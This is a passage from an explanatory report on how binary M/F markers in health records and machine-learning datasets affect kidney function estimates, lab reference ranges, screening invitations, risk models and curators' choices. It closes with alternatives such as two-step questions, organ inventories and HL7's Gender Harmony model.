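Nobody measured his GFR directly, so the correct figure is unknown, but his earlier blood test is a clue. With a creatinine of 0.9 and sex entered as F, the 2021 equation gives about 75. If F was still the right entry 15 months later, he had lost almost a third of his kidney function, although an ultrasound found kidneys of normal size. The male figure of 69 implies a much smaller change.

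*Effects of gender affirming hormone therapy with testosterone on renal function* (2025), a meta-analysis of three studies, found the same pattern in 407 people who had taken testosterone for a year. Their estimated kidney function had fallen by about 17 points when the researchers used the female value, and by less than 1 point with the male value. According to the paper, the early fall comes from a change in how much creatinine people produce, and kidney damage is unlikely.

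Direct measurements support that explanation. van Eeghen, Pyle and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling mechanisms underlying kidney function changes during sex hormone therapy*, measured the GFR of 44 people before they started hormones and three months later. The 21 who took testosterone gained almost 10% in lean mass, but their GFR did not change significantly. GFR rose by 3.6% in the 23 who took feminising hormones. However, the level of one protein linked to kidney injury more than doubled in the urine of the testosterone group.

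The evidence so far, which seems to favour an M for a man on testosterone, is limited because an estimate can stay steady and still be wrong. Turino Miranda, Dumanski and colleagues (2024), in *Glomerular filtration rate estimation in transgender and gender-diverse adults*, compared estimates with directly measured GFR in 24 healthy adults on hormones. They ran seven equations twice for each person, once with the sex assigned at birth and once with the person's gender identity. In both groups, most equations had less bias with the female value, which was the sex assigned at birth for the ten people on testosterone and the gender identity for the 14 trans women.

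The size of the difference is easy to check. Putting each group's median age and creatinine into the 2021 equation gives these approximate figures:

| Group | Median measured GFR | Estimate with F | Estimate with M |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on testosterone | 91 | 90 | 120 |
| Trans women | 99 | 98 | 122 |

The equation may overestimate kidney function in healthy young people generally, which would reconcile this finding with the earlier results. The participants' estimates would then have been too high before treatment, and switching to the male value would have kept them too high. The study had no comparison group of people who were not transgender, so it cannot test this. Turino Miranda and colleagues also say their sample was too small for a definitive comparison, and nobody in it had kidney disease.

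These findings leave doctors without a simple rule. NIDDK's *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy* says that the current equations are based on sex assigned at birth. That describes how the equations were built, but doesn't show that they work for someone whose muscle mass has changed. Sheikh and colleagues pass on a suggestion to calculate both the male and female values and choose the one that better matches the patient's muscle mass. For a muscular trans man, this would usually select the male value, which did worse in the only comparison with measured GFR described here. According to *A Holistic Framework for the Evaluation of Kidney Function* (2024), whether M or F is more appropriate "is unknown".

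Calculating both figures is still useful, because the choice of letter won't affect the decision if they fall on the same side of a threshold. When they don't, a second blood test can help. It measures cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys also filter and whose level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. In NIDDK's formula for cystatin C alone, an F lowers the estimate by 7% instead of 25%. In the formula that combines it with creatinine, the reduction is 16%, again for creatinine levels above 0.9. NIDDK recommends the combined formula when an estimate is close to a critical value. Turino Miranda and colleagues also found that formulas with no sex term were about as accurate as the ordinary cystatin C ones.

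Inflammation, smoking, body fat and probably hormones affect cystatin C levels. *Approach to Interpreting Common Laboratory Pathology Tests in Transgender Individuals* (2020) notes that the test also costs more than a creatinine test and is harder to get. For a decision such as a kidney transplant, measuring GFR directly may be worth the trouble.

Overestimating kidney function can also do harm, by hiding disease or leading to an overdose. *Risk of advanced chronic kidney disease in transgender individuals* (van Zijverden, van Eeghen and colleagues, 2025) followed patients of an Amsterdam gender clinic through a national registry. Among 1,612 trans men, eight developed advanced kidney disease, 3.8 times as many as expected for women of similar age and circumstances and 2.6 times as many as expected for men. Eight cases are few, and because the definition of advanced disease included an eGFR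 below 30, the recorded sex marker may have influenced who counted as a case. But the finding is a good reason not to dismiss every low eGFR in a trans man as an effect of muscle mass.

### Ranges, orders and invitations

Laboratories usually print a reference range, the values expected in healthy people, beside each result and flag any result outside it. Turino Miranda and colleagues list the creatinine ranges of a laboratory service in Alberta as 50 to 120 µmol/L for males and 40 to 100 for females. A result of 110 is therefore normal for a patient marked M and high for one marked F. If the range doesn't suit the patient, the doctor may order unnecessary tests because the result was flagged, or miss a real problem because it wasn't.

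The best reference range for a patient on hormones varies by test. A 2022 feature by ADLM, an association for laboratory medicine, describes a study in which trans women and non-binary people on a stable dose of oestrogen had nearly the same creatinine range as other women. Other studies have had mixed results. *Gender Reassignment and the Role of the Laboratory* (2024) reports that studies of liver enzymes also conflict. At least two found no clinically significant change, while another recommended using the ranges for the patient's affirmed gender after testosterone treatment.

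Other programs use the letter as a switch. Suppose that patient 5, the trans man with a uterus and ovaries, has a creatinine level of 110, and that each program below checks only his marker.

| Use of the marker | If marked F | If marked M |
|---|---|---|
| Reference range for creatinine | Result flagged as high | Result shown as normal |
| Invitation to cervical screening | Sent | Not sent |
| Order for a pregnancy test | Accepted | May be rejected |
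| Title on letters and labels | Probably wrong | Right |

Neither letter works for every row. If he chooses the M so that staff will address him properly, he may have to arrange his own cervical screening. If he keeps the F, he gets the invitation but may find the appointment unpleasant enough to avoid. The review of English records described earlier linked poor recording of sex to missed screening, but people also miss it for other reasons, as one of the patients in the Canadian case below shows.

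The best-known clinical example is a case that Stroumsa and colleagues described in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019, of a man with abdominal pain who was pregnant. Albert and Delano cite the article among their evidence that sex and gender minorities receive incorrect, delayed or denied treatment. Busy clinicians have little reason to question the assumption that a patient marked M can't be pregnant, because it is usually right, and software that rejects a pregnancy test for such a patient removes one chance to discover the mistake. A single case shows that this kind of failure happens, but not how often. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many men who could be pregnant come to emergency departments, which they can't learn from records that contain only an M or F.

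### A laboratory that insisted on an M or an F

Patient 6 would face a more basic problem if a laboratory refused to test them until they chose male or female. This happened in 2019 to Noa Moses, a non-binary patient who went for a blood draw at LifeLabs, a private laboratory company in Canada. The Advocate's *A nonbinary patient needed bloodwork. Lab staff demanded a gender they weren’t* (2026) reports that staff questioned Moses near a waiting area, where other patients could hear. A staff member offered to settle the matter by phoning Moses's doctor, but could not reach the doctor.

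Moses and two transgender patients complained to the British Columbia Human Rights Tribunal, which found that LifeLabs and its subsidiary Excelleris Technologies had discriminated against all three. The tribunal awarded them a combined 32,000 Canadian dollars for injury to their dignity, feelings and self-respect, plus compensation for lost wages and the cost of expert evidence. Its *Recently released decisions* (2026) lists the final decision in *Moses and others v. Lifelabs LP and another* under 29 October 2026.

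The other two complaints concerned the record itself. After a long discussion that people in the waiting room could hear, LifeLabs refused to update one patient's marker and kept using the sex assigned at birth. The other patient's laboratory reports misgendered him. According to CityNews' *B.C. lab ordered to pay $32K for misgendering transgender, non-binary patients* (2026), one of the patients opted out of necessary cancer screening to avoid going through the same thing again. That patient knew about the screening, so a correct invitation would not have helped.

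Theressa Etmanski, who decided the case, accepted that a patient's sex may be medically relevant to laboratory work, but said there was "no evidence before me" that the company's standard was medically necessary or justified. She did not rule that laboratories never need to know a patient's sex, and the kidney equation shows that they sometimes do, at least as things stand. But staff can draw blood and measure creatinine without an M or F. Only the estimate and the reference range depend on the letter, and a doctor who knows the patient can work those out later, provided the blood test was done.

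Etmanski ordered LifeLabs to update its policies and training on gender identity and to offer transgender and non-binary patients a private place to talk. Better conversations at the front desk would prevent much of what the three patients described, even if the software still had only two values. The ruling is strong evidence of what happened to these patients, but it does not show how common such treatment is or whether LifeLabs still had the same practices seven years later.

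### Risk models that learn from the marker

A prediction model can use the M or F more subtly than a screening program does, because it learns from past patients how much weight to give the letter. The HIV-prevention model described earlier found no cases among patients marked female, which can happen even when the model's arithmetic is correct.

Suppose that, among patients with no warning signs, 20 in 10,000 of those marked male and 1 in 10,000 of those marked female will acquire HIV, and that a recent sexually transmitted infection multiplies anyone's risk by ten. A woman with a recent infection then has a risk of 10 in 10,000, half that of a man with no warning signs. If a clinic contacts everyone whose risk is above 50 in 10,000 according to a model, it will reach men with a recent infection, whose risk is 200 in 10,000, but no women. The model would miss every case among women even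 if all its predictions were accurate.

A lower threshold for women would find some of those cases, but the clinic would have to contact 1,000 women with a recent infection for each one who would otherwise acquire HIV, compared with 50 men. The model can't determine whether that is worthwhile. It depends on what contacting people costs and how much it bothers them.

The marker matters most for people whose risk it represents badly. In this invented clinic, a trans woman with a recent infection has a predicted risk of 200 in 10,000 if her record shows an M and 10 in 10,000 if it shows an F. If she changed her marker to F so that staff would treat her respectfully, she would drop off the list of people to contact, though her exposure had not changed. HIV programmes particularly need to reach trans women. Sheikh and colleagues cite official US figures for 2009 to 2014 in which trans women made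 up 84% of about 2,300 transgender people diagnosed with HIV.

The real model's developers had too few diagnosed transgender patients to test its performance by gender identity. A model can therefore go into use without anyone knowing whether it works for the patients whose markers are least reliable. Few readers of the research would notice this gap, because only a handful of the machine-learning papers that Albert and Delano examined identified sex as a two-valued variable.

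Researchers can still find out how much a model depends on the marker by changing only that letter. The kidney calculation above is a test of this kind. With a language model, they can submit a patient description several times, changing only the words for the patient's identity. If the same chest pain leads to a scan for a man but an anxiety referral for a trans man, the difference must come from those words or from random variation in the model's answers, which repeated runs can measure.

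Such an experiment needs no transgender patients' records, so it avoids the problem of small numbers and the risk to privacy. But a changed answer isn't necessarily wrong. Asking a trans man with abdominal pain whether he could be pregnant is good medicine, and a model that gave him the same advice as every other man could miss a pregnancy like the one Stroumsa and colleagues reported. A model can also give every patient the same wrong answer. Researchers therefore need an independent standard for judging the answers, such as the measured GFR in the kidney studies or the judgement of doctors who have not seen the model's answers.

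Written cases also state the patient's identity plainly, whereas real records may omit it or contradict themselves, as patient Doe's did. A real patient's doctor may notice a strange recommendation or follow it. These experiments can show that a model treats identities differently, but they can't measure how many patients it harms.

### What removing or replacing the column would do

Leaving out the marker to avoid these problems would make the kidney equation's estimates worse for most people. If the equation used a single formula halfway, in proportional terms, between the male and female ones, the 40-year-old with a creatinine of 1.2 would score about 68. If the present formulas are right for most men and women, that is about 10 points too low for a man and 9 points too high for a woman. Some women would receive drugs that their kidneys could not clear properly, and some healthy men would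 be refused the same drugs.

Earlier equations for estimating kidney function also had a separate adjustment for Black patients, which the 2021 version removed. NIDDK no longer recommends the adjustment because race does not reliably account for genetic diversity. In the data used to check the new creatinine equation, the equation underestimated kidney function by 3.6 points for Black patients and overestimated it by 3.9 points for everyone else. The gap in bias between the groups grew from 3.2 points under the old equation to 7.6. NIDDK considers the added error acceptable for routine decisions. When the race-free equation used cystatin C as well as creatinine, the gap was 3.0 points, slightly smaller than under the old creatinine equation.

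The race figures come from measurements in large groups, so they are better evidence about removing an attribute than anything available for transgender patients. They suggest that removing a crude category makes predictions less accurate unless something more direct replaces it. Cystatin C can replace race in estimates of kidney function, but many other predictions have no such substitute.

Keeping the adjustment for sex may also carry risks for people who are not transgender. Chronic kidney disease is more common in women, but kidney failure is more common in men. A National Academies report lists inaccurate sex-based equations among the possible reasons, along with women's longer lives. If an F in the record lowers some women's estimates of kidney function too far, doctors will diagnose kidney disease in women who don't have it. This explanation is unproven, but if it is correct, the error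 affects far more people than the errors in transgender patients' results.

Removing the marker has a different effect in the HIV example. If half of the patients are women, a model without sex would give everyone with a recent infection a risk of about 105 in 10,000. The clinic would contact those women as well as the men, and would find some of the cases it had missed. But the predicted risk would be about ten times too high for the women and about half the correct figure for the men. A higher threshold, such as 150 in 10,000, would leave out everyone, including the men at highest risk. Dropping sex can therefore make risk estimates less accurate and still help a neglected group, depending on how the clinic uses the estimates.

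Replacing the old marker with gender identity is no safer as a general rule. Patient 5 would lose his invitation to cervical screening. A trans woman might be invited to the same screening, which she doesn't need, and a program that sends prostate check reminders would not send her one. In Turino Miranda and colleagues' study, the same replacement would have improved kidney function estimates for the trans women but worsened most estimates for the people on testosterone.

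The kidney equation has no coefficient for a non-binary person, so entering patient 6's gender identity would not produce a result. Three of the ten people on testosterone in that study were non-binary or gender non-conforming, and the researchers had to assign them a binary gender identity to calculate an estimate based on it.

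## Curators who disagree with the categories they use

Like the kidney researchers, curators sometimes have to fit people into categories that do not describe them. Zhao and colleagues interviewed curators, some of whom had set out to make a fair dataset but ended up using categories they thought unfair.

### Thirty interviews

Zhao and colleagues contacted 204 people, beginning with people who had created public datasets and then using social media, mailing lists and referrals. Ninety-five did not reply, 51 declined and 28 did not qualify. The remaining 30 had each curated at least one machine-learning dataset that was meant to be fair, by their own definition of "fair". The interviews took place between November 2023 and March 2024 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Twenty-three of the curators worked at universities, and 13 were graduate students. Nineteen were in North America, eight in Europe,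 and one each in South Asia, West Africa, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Most worked with text, speech or images, and only three worked with tables, the usual form of a hospital dataset.

The researchers began analysing the transcripts with a list of codes, or labels for recurring themes, drawn from earlier literature. Four of them coded the same interview independently, compared their results and revised the list, then did the same with a second interview. They divided the other 28 among themselves and met four times to agree on the main themes. Most transcripts therefore seem to have had a single coder. That is common in this kind of research, which is better suited to identifying kinds of problems than to counting them.

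The findings on taxonomies rest on very few people:

| What curators reported | Interviewees cited |
|---|---|
| Using regions such as "Asia" while knowing that they are internally varied | One |
| Wanting the finest possible categories, but lacking the data and time | One |
| Finding that binary gender in medical data erases many identities | Two |
| Using inadequate categories against their own beliefs | No number given |

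The last row matters most here, and it is the only one without a number. The third row doesn't show that only two of the 30 curators object to binary gender, because the prepared questions asked about fairness, difficulties and trade-offs in general, and none mentioned gender or categories. A curator who never raised the subject may have agreed with the two who did, disagreed with them, or not thought about it.

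One of the two said the dataset had no fuller information on gender because the healthcare system did not record a non-binary option. This curator used the data and discussed the limitation in the resulting paper. A third interviewee, who did not work on medical records as far as the study shows, objected to classification more broadly, saying it is rigid and fails to represent queerness. This interviewee urged researchers to ask whether a project fits their own gender, sexuality and philosophy of life, and whether they would still want to do it if it didn't.

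### Why they comply

The most obvious pressure on curators to use categories they disagree with comes from the source data. A curator who takes over a hospital's records cannot add information the hospital never collected, whatever the curator's views or budget.

A second pressure comes from the norms of the discipline. Zhao and colleagues conclude that curators had to fit their ideas of fairness to these norms, which in machine learning favour work on models over work on data. A curator who spends an extra year improving the categories may get little credit for it. One interviewee called data "a second-class citizen", and another had never heard colleagues discuss whether a dataset had to be fair.

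New categories also make a dataset harder to compare with others. One curator built a collection of images from many parts of the world but could not show that it was fairer than existing ones, because the test would have required another fair dataset. A curator who recorded four genders would face a similar problem if every earlier result covered only two.

The evidence about reviewers concerns a related problem, disagreement among annotators, the people who label the data. Some curators wanted to keep these disagreements because the question was a matter of opinion, but reviewers might still ask for a score for how often the annotators agreed and treat a low score as a sign of poor data. A reviewer might plausibly ask for the standard gender categories too, though none of the curators quoted in the study described this.

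The two curators who objected to binary gender in medical data faced financial and legal obstacles in other parts of their work. One offered medical experts $75 or $100 an hour to label X-rays and other scans and still had trouble finding any. The other prepared a clinical dataset, then learned that French privacy law did not allow its release. A team with these problems is unlikely to go back to thousands of patients to ask a better question about gender.

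These pressures differ in strength. Missing data and legal prohibitions can make a better category impossible, and lack of money can make it nearly impossible. Norms, comparability and reviewers only make a better category harder to adopt, usually because the curator would lose time or career prospects. When curators say they were "forced" to use a category, it helps to ask which of these pressures they mean.

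### Practitioners in companies

Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations who tested products for bias or knew the rules on using demographic data. Thirty-four worked at for-profit technology companies, and about four-fifths were in the United States.

Their main complaint was having no demographic data at all, and almost all of them described access to it as a serious obstacle. Companies that collected their own data nearly always had gender and age, but few had race, partly because European data protection law treats race as more sensitive than gender. One manager said that gender therefore took priority, "because we can do something about that". So fairness researchers may pay a lot of attention to a binary gender column simply because the data is available.

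People who did have data often disliked the categories. A manager at a company that makes hiring software complained that the official employment categories, which dated from the 1960s, gave people six boxes for race and two for gender. Others kept the usual categories out of tradition or because changing them would be difficult. Those who wanted finer categories didn't know how many to add. A researcher asked to expand one company's list said that it could easily reach 20 or even 100 entries. A manager in healthcare worried about patients so unusual that nobody could work out how to help them.

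Company employees also faced a veto that academics in the other study did not describe. When one researcher found that a product worked badly for some group, the policy team would ask why anyone had tested for it when the company had no policy on that group. A substantial minority of those interviewed had shelved work for reasons like this. Lawyers worried that if a company found discrimination and had no plan to fix it, the finding could be used against it in court. An employee may be unable to do a study that an academic who dislikes the category could usually publish with a caveat.

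Healthcare was a partial exception, although only four of the 38 people worked in it. Clinicians often need demographic data for treatment, so the fairness teams could generally get it. One team found that a model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for people who spoke English as a second language. The team traced part of the problem to a lack of Spanish-language material about sepsis. They would have missed the problem if the hospital had not recorded language, or if they had discarded the column to avoid discrimination.

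Both studies found that people who care about fairness often work with categories they consider poor. The studies aren't entirely independent, since Alice Xiang co-wrote both. Both teams recruited some interviewees through personal contacts or referrals, which probably brought in more people who were already worried about the subject.

### Objections that nobody thinks to raise

A curator can disagree with a category only after noticing it. Someone who has always ticked "male" or "female" on forms without hesitation may copy the two boxes into a dataset without realising there was a decision to make. The term positionality refers to how people's backgrounds and identities shape choices like this. One of the curators Zhao and colleagues interviewed described it as "stuff we swim in" without realising it is there. The researchers point out that its effect on a finished dataset is hard to assess.

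To support the general point, they cite *Products of Positionality* (Scheuerman and Brubaker, 2024), which covers how technology workers shape concepts of identity in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. Scheuerman is also one of the interview study's two lead authors. If they are right, the curators who object to a category are a biased sample of those who use it, and a lack of complaints from the rest is poor evidence that the category works.

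The same applies to the people who fill in the labels. For *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025) interviewed and observed freelance and outsourced workers who collect and label images. Clients expect these workers to be fast and objective, but the workers' backgrounds influence how they label identity, and the clients' instructions don't account for this. A curator with strong views about inclusion could therefore make things worse by adding "non-binary" to a list of labels for photographs, because the workers would have to guess who belonged there from their own ideas of what a non-binary person looks like.

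### Papers that criticise their own categories

Two recent papers show the conflict. In the first, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled nearly 200 million pictures of people in a huge collection of captioned web images, which developers use to train programs that generate or interpret pictures. Three AI models sorted a sample into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". "Mixed" meant that people of different genders appeared in the same picture, and "unclear" meant that there was no visible person or no clue to the person's gender. Neither label was meant for non-binary people. The researchers then trained a classifier, mostly on examples where all three models agreed, and used it to label the rest.

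Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are not exhaustive and that assigning identities to people can be "ethically fraught". They used seven categories that combine race with ethnicity, a scheme they call "inherently inconsistent" but kept "to align with prior work".

No hospital or government imposed these categories on the curators. A better defence than lack of data is that they were measuring perceived gender, the gender a viewer would assume. That is arguably the right thing to measure in a study of what models learn from pictures, just as observed race is in a study of police stops. When two people checked 648 of the images, they and the classifier never confused "male" with "female". But this agreement is only about appearance and does not show how the people in the pictures would describe themselves.

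In the second paper, *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked four successive versions of a language model to write 19,200 short stories about workers in 15 occupations. The prompt specified the worker's gender for half of the stories. For the rest, the researchers compared the genders the model generated with the share of women in each occupation in US labour statistics. They used two genders because the statistics have only two. They acknowledge that gender identity is not binary, and say their study cannot measure how models portray non-binary people or use neopronouns (newer alternatives to "he" and "she").

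This explanation fits the half of the study that used the labour statistics. It is less convincing for the other half, in which Gadhia and colleagues compared stories about men with stories about women, for example in how positive they were, because those comparisons didn't need the statistics. The researchers could have obtained data on non-binary workers by adding 30 profiles (15 occupations at two levels of education), each with ten stories from each of four versions of the model at each of four settings of randomness. That makes 4,800 more stories, a quarter of the number they already had. The drawback is that they also compared the two halves of the study with each other, and the new group would have appeared in only one half.

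Nobody seems to have counted how many papers use binary gender while describing it as inadequate. These two papers show that researchers still do it, but not how often. Judging by the papers that Albert and Delano examined, medical machine learning papers may be more likely to say nothing about the problem than to include a disclaimer. There is some evidence about a related kind of disclosure, statements in which authors describe their own backgrounds. *Exploring Positionality in HCI* (2025) reviews such statements in research on how people use computers and surveys 75 researchers. It reports that people often regard the statements as a box-ticking exercise, and that authors seldom discuss how their backgrounds influenced the work.

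### "I had no other data"

Curators who use a category they disagree with can defend themselves as follows:

1. No better categories were available.
2. Withholding the dataset would have helped nobody.
3. The paper warned readers about the categories.
4. So the curator did nothing wrong.

Whether the first premise is true depends on where the data came from. It is true for a researcher who downloads MIMIC-IV, who gets one gender column and can't ask the patients anything. It is debatable for a researcher at the Mayo Clinic, which has recorded gender identity for only some of its patients, because that researcher could choose between a larger sample and better categories. It is false for the creators of the LAION labels, who could have chosen any categories they liked.

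Even if a hospital's records limit a curator to two values, the curator still decides what to call the column and what to conclude from it. The curator is therefore responsible for describing an M or F field whose meaning is undocumented as "gender identity", or for claiming that a model works equally well for people of all genders after testing it on two.

Earlier curators also help determine what is available. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues point out in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* that the available data determines what software for analysing faces can do. Girrbach and colleagues took their racial categories from three published datasets, and the next team can now cite four. Each team can truthfully say that it followed existing practice, while making that practice a little harder to change.

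The second premise is stronger. If a curator refused to release the invented hospital's table, patient 6 would still be recorded as "Male", and researchers could no longer check whether a model missed more illness in women than in men. The binary labels in the LAION study were useful too. The researchers needed labels of some kind to show that simple counts of how often each gender appeared alongside certain words in the training data predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in two well-known models.

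But a defence that works for one curator may fail for curators as a group. If every team accepts the hospital's two boxes without comment, the hospital has no reason to change its form. One complaint probably won't change the form, but 20 might. Curators can complain without withholding anything, so they can still act even if the second premise is true.

Withholding makes more sense when the labels themselves might do harm. *Identity + Algorithms*, a page of research summaries from the University of Colorado Boulder, describes a 2018 study in which Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 transgender people about automatic gender recognition software. The interviewees' attitudes were overwhelmingly negative. They doubted that a program could recognise something so subjective, and worried about privacy and being misgendered. The same research group later concluded that people find it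 extremely difficult to trace their own pictures through datasets, so most of those labelled in LAION-400M will never know and can't object. As a middle course, Girrbach and colleagues consider giving out the labels and the classifier only on request, to people who acknowledge the ethical problems.

An existing hospital column raises less of this worry because the curator isn't making new guesses about people. But "not publishing helps nobody" would be an odd reason to create labels that the people concerned had said they did not want.

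The third premise is that a warning does some good. None of the studies described here tested whether a disclaimer changes what later users do, and the indirect evidence is mostly discouraging. The curators interviewed by Zhao and colleagues could not tell who was using their datasets. Counting citations didn't help much, because people may cite a paper for its ideas without ever opening the data. One curator learned of a misuse only because a researcher wrote to ask about confusing results.

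*Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, by Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, cites research showing that datasets created for one task are often used for others, and that people build new datasets out of old ones. People who reuse a column can easily miss a warning that appears only in the limitations section of the original paper. UK Biobank's notes on its sex field are just as easy to miss.

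A general warning that gender is not binary is probably less useful than a specific one, because it gives readers nothing to act on. Gadhia and colleagues name the conclusions that their study cannot support, which should at least stop a careful reader from drawing them. An access agreement shows the warning to everyone who requests the data, but they may agree to it without following it, and people who get the data second-hand may never see it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that curators also report the categories they would ideally have used. An experiment could test the effect of these warnings fairly cheaply by giving two groups of researchers the same table, with a warning for only one group, and comparing how they describe the sex or gender column in their results.

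Until then, a disclaimer is worth having as honest reporting, but there is no good reason to think it repairs the data. The defence as a whole therefore works best for a researcher who inherited the column, described it accurately and drew no conclusions about people it leaves out. It doesn't work for someone who designed the categories and could have designed others.

Responsibility for a wrong category should depend more on what each person or organisation could have changed than on whether they knew it was wrong. The hospital can change its form, a funder can pay for better data, and a conference can tell its reviewers not to mark down a dataset for having unfamiliar categories. The researcher who downloads the table can change very little except the description. Judging curators more harshly because they knew the category was wrong, as a critic might, can't be right as a general rule,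 because it would reward people for not thinking. It would judge the team that never discussed fairness less harshly than the curator who described the problem in print. Zhao and colleagues found that the burden of fairness already falls mostly on the few people who care about it.

### When curators' convictions are the problem

The curators discussed so far have reasonable objections, but there are good reasons to be cautious about acting on them. If ten curators each redefine gender according to their own convictions, nobody can pool their datasets, and a difference between two hospitals may come from the definitions instead of the patients. Curators also have no special authority to decide how people should be categorized. A manager interviewed by Andrus and colleagues said that almost nobody feels entitled to say which groups matter.

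People's convictions can also reflect only their own society. A curator in the other study complained that much fairness research concerns race as Americans understand it, which does not suit a South Asian country, even though the people who imported those categories presumably believed in them.

A curator might instead sincerely believe that sex at birth is the only thing worth recording. Acting on that belief, the curator might delete a gender identity column, or change patient 5's M to an F without asking him. Anyone who thinks curators should follow their consciences on gender has to explain why this curator shouldn't.

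One rule that treats both sides alike would let curators use their convictions to decide what to collect, what to add and which projects to refuse, but not to overwrite or delete existing entries. People who disagree with an added column can ignore it, but nobody can recover a deleted one. The rule has exceptions, since a patient may ask for an entry to be corrected or removed, and some information is too dangerous to keep. It also protects bad entries. Patient 6 remains "Male" in the hospital's original column until somebody asks the patient, although the curator can add a note that the form offered only two choices.

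Curators cannot always defer to their field. Medicine has no single definition of what "M" means in a record, so a curator of medical data must choose one and state it. Where a convention exists, such as the two categories in US labour statistics, a curator who departs from it should expect to provide a way to convert the new categories back into the old ones.

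## Other ways to record and report sex and gender

A curator who can change the form has better options than a binary M/F field. That field has been used as a proxy for what a person's documents say, their gender identity, their organs and their hormones. Each alternative records some of these directly and leaves out others, so none replaces the old field for every purpose.

### Asking two questions

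The most widely recommended change is the two-step question, which asks for sex recorded at birth and then for current gender. The US National Academies' 2022 report on survey measures proposed "What sex were you assigned at birth, on your original birth certificate?", followed by "What is your current gender?" Respondents can answer the second question with female, male, transgender or a different term that they write in. American Indian and Alaska Native respondents can also choose "Two-Spirit", an Indigenous identity.

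The analyst then compares the two answers. Patient 5, the trans man, would answer "female" and then either "male" or "transgender", and either pair identifies him as trans. If a form asked only the second question, he would have to choose between two true answers, and if he ticked "male", the analyst could not tell that he is trans. Patient 6 could write "non-binary" in the space.

The National Academies panel advised health researchers to collect gender by default and to add sex only where bodily traits matter. The new English record standard instead prioritizes sex at birth, its only mandatory item on sex or gender.

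The two-step question doesn't show which organs patients have now or what hormones they take, and it asks every trans patient to disclose a history that may have nothing to do with the visit. It also misses most intersex people. A woman with androgen insensitivity, for example, would usually answer "female" twice. Adding "intersex" to the list of genders would not solve this. *Gender harmony* (McClure, Macumber and colleagues, 2021) quotes the advocacy group interACT, which warns that people without intersex traits may tick the box because they take the word to mean something like non-binary. The National Academies proposed a separate question about intersex traits instead.

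### Refusals, misreadings and slips

In the 2021 census of England and Wales, 94% of people aged 16 and over answered the voluntary question on gender identity. At Rush, the Chicago hospital, gender identity was missing from the records of 76% of patients. People may be more guarded with a receptionist than on a census form, but the gap suggests that many hospital fields are empty because nobody asked the patients.

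Wording affects the answers more than it affects the response rate. Three recent censuses used different designs:

| Census | What the form asked | Counted as trans or non-binary | Counted as non-binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 2021 | Whether gender is the same as sex registered at birth | 0.54% | 0.06% |
| Scotland, 2022 | Whether the person is trans, with examples | 0.44% | 0.20% |
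| Canada, 2021 | Sex at birth, then gender (two-step) | 0.33% | 0.14% |

The English and Welsh question made people compare their sex and gender in a single sentence, which probably helps to explain why people with limited English so often misread it. In Canada, statisticians made the comparison instead. Canada recorded more than twice the share of non-binary people, although its form didn't name that identity either. Nobody knows the true figure in any of these countries, so the table can't show which design is most accurate. In Canada, one person could answer for a whole household and might not know everyone's gender identity.

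In the two-step design, a person who isn't trans will appear to be trans if they tick the wrong box on either question. Suppose that 500 people in 100,000 are trans, and that 0.1% of the others tick the wrong box on each question. These mistakes would add about 199 people, or 28% of everyone whose answers differ. The remedy is to read both answers back to anyone whose answers differ and ask whether they are correct, as the US National Crime Victimization Survey has done. If this caught 90% of the mistakes, about 20 would remain, or 4% of those whose answers still differ. The check would take little time because only about 700 people would need it.

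### Write-in answers and several ticks

A write-in space lets patients describe themselves accurately, but someone has to code the descriptions before software can use them. Otherwise, the software would count "Non-binary", "nonbinary" and "NB" as three genders. A form can offer both a short list and a write-in space, provided that the hospital stores the patient's words beside the code so analysts can redo the coding later.

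Letting patients tick several boxes removes another artificial choice, because patient 5 can mark both "male" and "transgender". The analyst must still decide whether to count him in one group or both, as with a patient who ticks two ethnicities. The National Academies' wording allows only one gender, which makes the tables simpler but the answers less complete.

Whatever options a dataset offers, it should record why a field is blank. HL7 Australia's *AU Base Implementation Guide* includes a code for patients who were asked and declined to answer, and a change request, HL7's *FHIR 43718*, proposed another for patients who were not asked. If Rush's empty fields had carried codes like these, researchers could have told how many patients declined.

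### Recording the organ or the hormone

An organ inventory lists which relevant organs a patient has, was born without or has had removed. Patient 5's inventory would show a cervix, a uterus and ovaries, and no prostate. A screening program that checks the inventory for a cervix would invite him whatever his marker. It could also stop sending routine invitations to women whose cervix was removed in a hysterectomy, a much larger group than trans men.

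Inventories are often incomplete, however. HL7 points out that patients may be unconscious or decline to give this information, that busy staff may forget to ask, and that records may arrive from a system with no field for it. An inventory also goes out of date when a patient has an operation and nobody updates it. It takes less work to ask one question when a doctor orders a particular test, such as "Does the patient have a prostate?" This collects the information when it is needed and avoids a long questionnaire at registration.

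For many blood tests, hormones matter more than organs. Testosterone raises red blood cell counts, so a recent testosterone level is a better guide to patient 5's expected count than either letter. It would also help with patients who aren't transgender but whose hormones are unusual for their sex. But a single reading gives the level at only one moment, and levels can rise and fall between injections. Most patients have never had the test, and those who have usually had a medical reason for it, so a study limited to them could be badly unrepresentative.

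Albert and Delano recommend using organs, hormone status and other specific variables where possible instead of treating sex as one stable category. The best variable for a model is generally the one closest to the mechanism being predicted. Even a hormone level can be too indirect for a kidney estimate, which depends more on muscle, so cystatin C or a direct measurement can help. A nurse can't use any of these measurements to determine how to address the patient.

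### The Gender Harmony model

The standards organisation HL7 has tried to fit all these facts into one design. Its Gender Harmony project began in May 2019, and a group that included software companies, clinicians and people with relevant personal experience met weekly for two years. As McClure and colleagues describe it, the resulting model has five elements. Two of them are the name a patient wants staff to use and the patient's pronouns. The other three replace the single sex or gender field:

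- **Gender identity** comes only from the person. Nobody can assign it, so a newborn has a recorded sex but no gender identity.
- **Recorded sex or gender** is an entry copied from a document or another system, stored with a note of where it came from.
- **Sex parameter for clinical use** tells staff or software which sex-based setting or reference range to apply, judging from evidence such as organs or hormone tests. It can apply to the whole patient or to one test or order.

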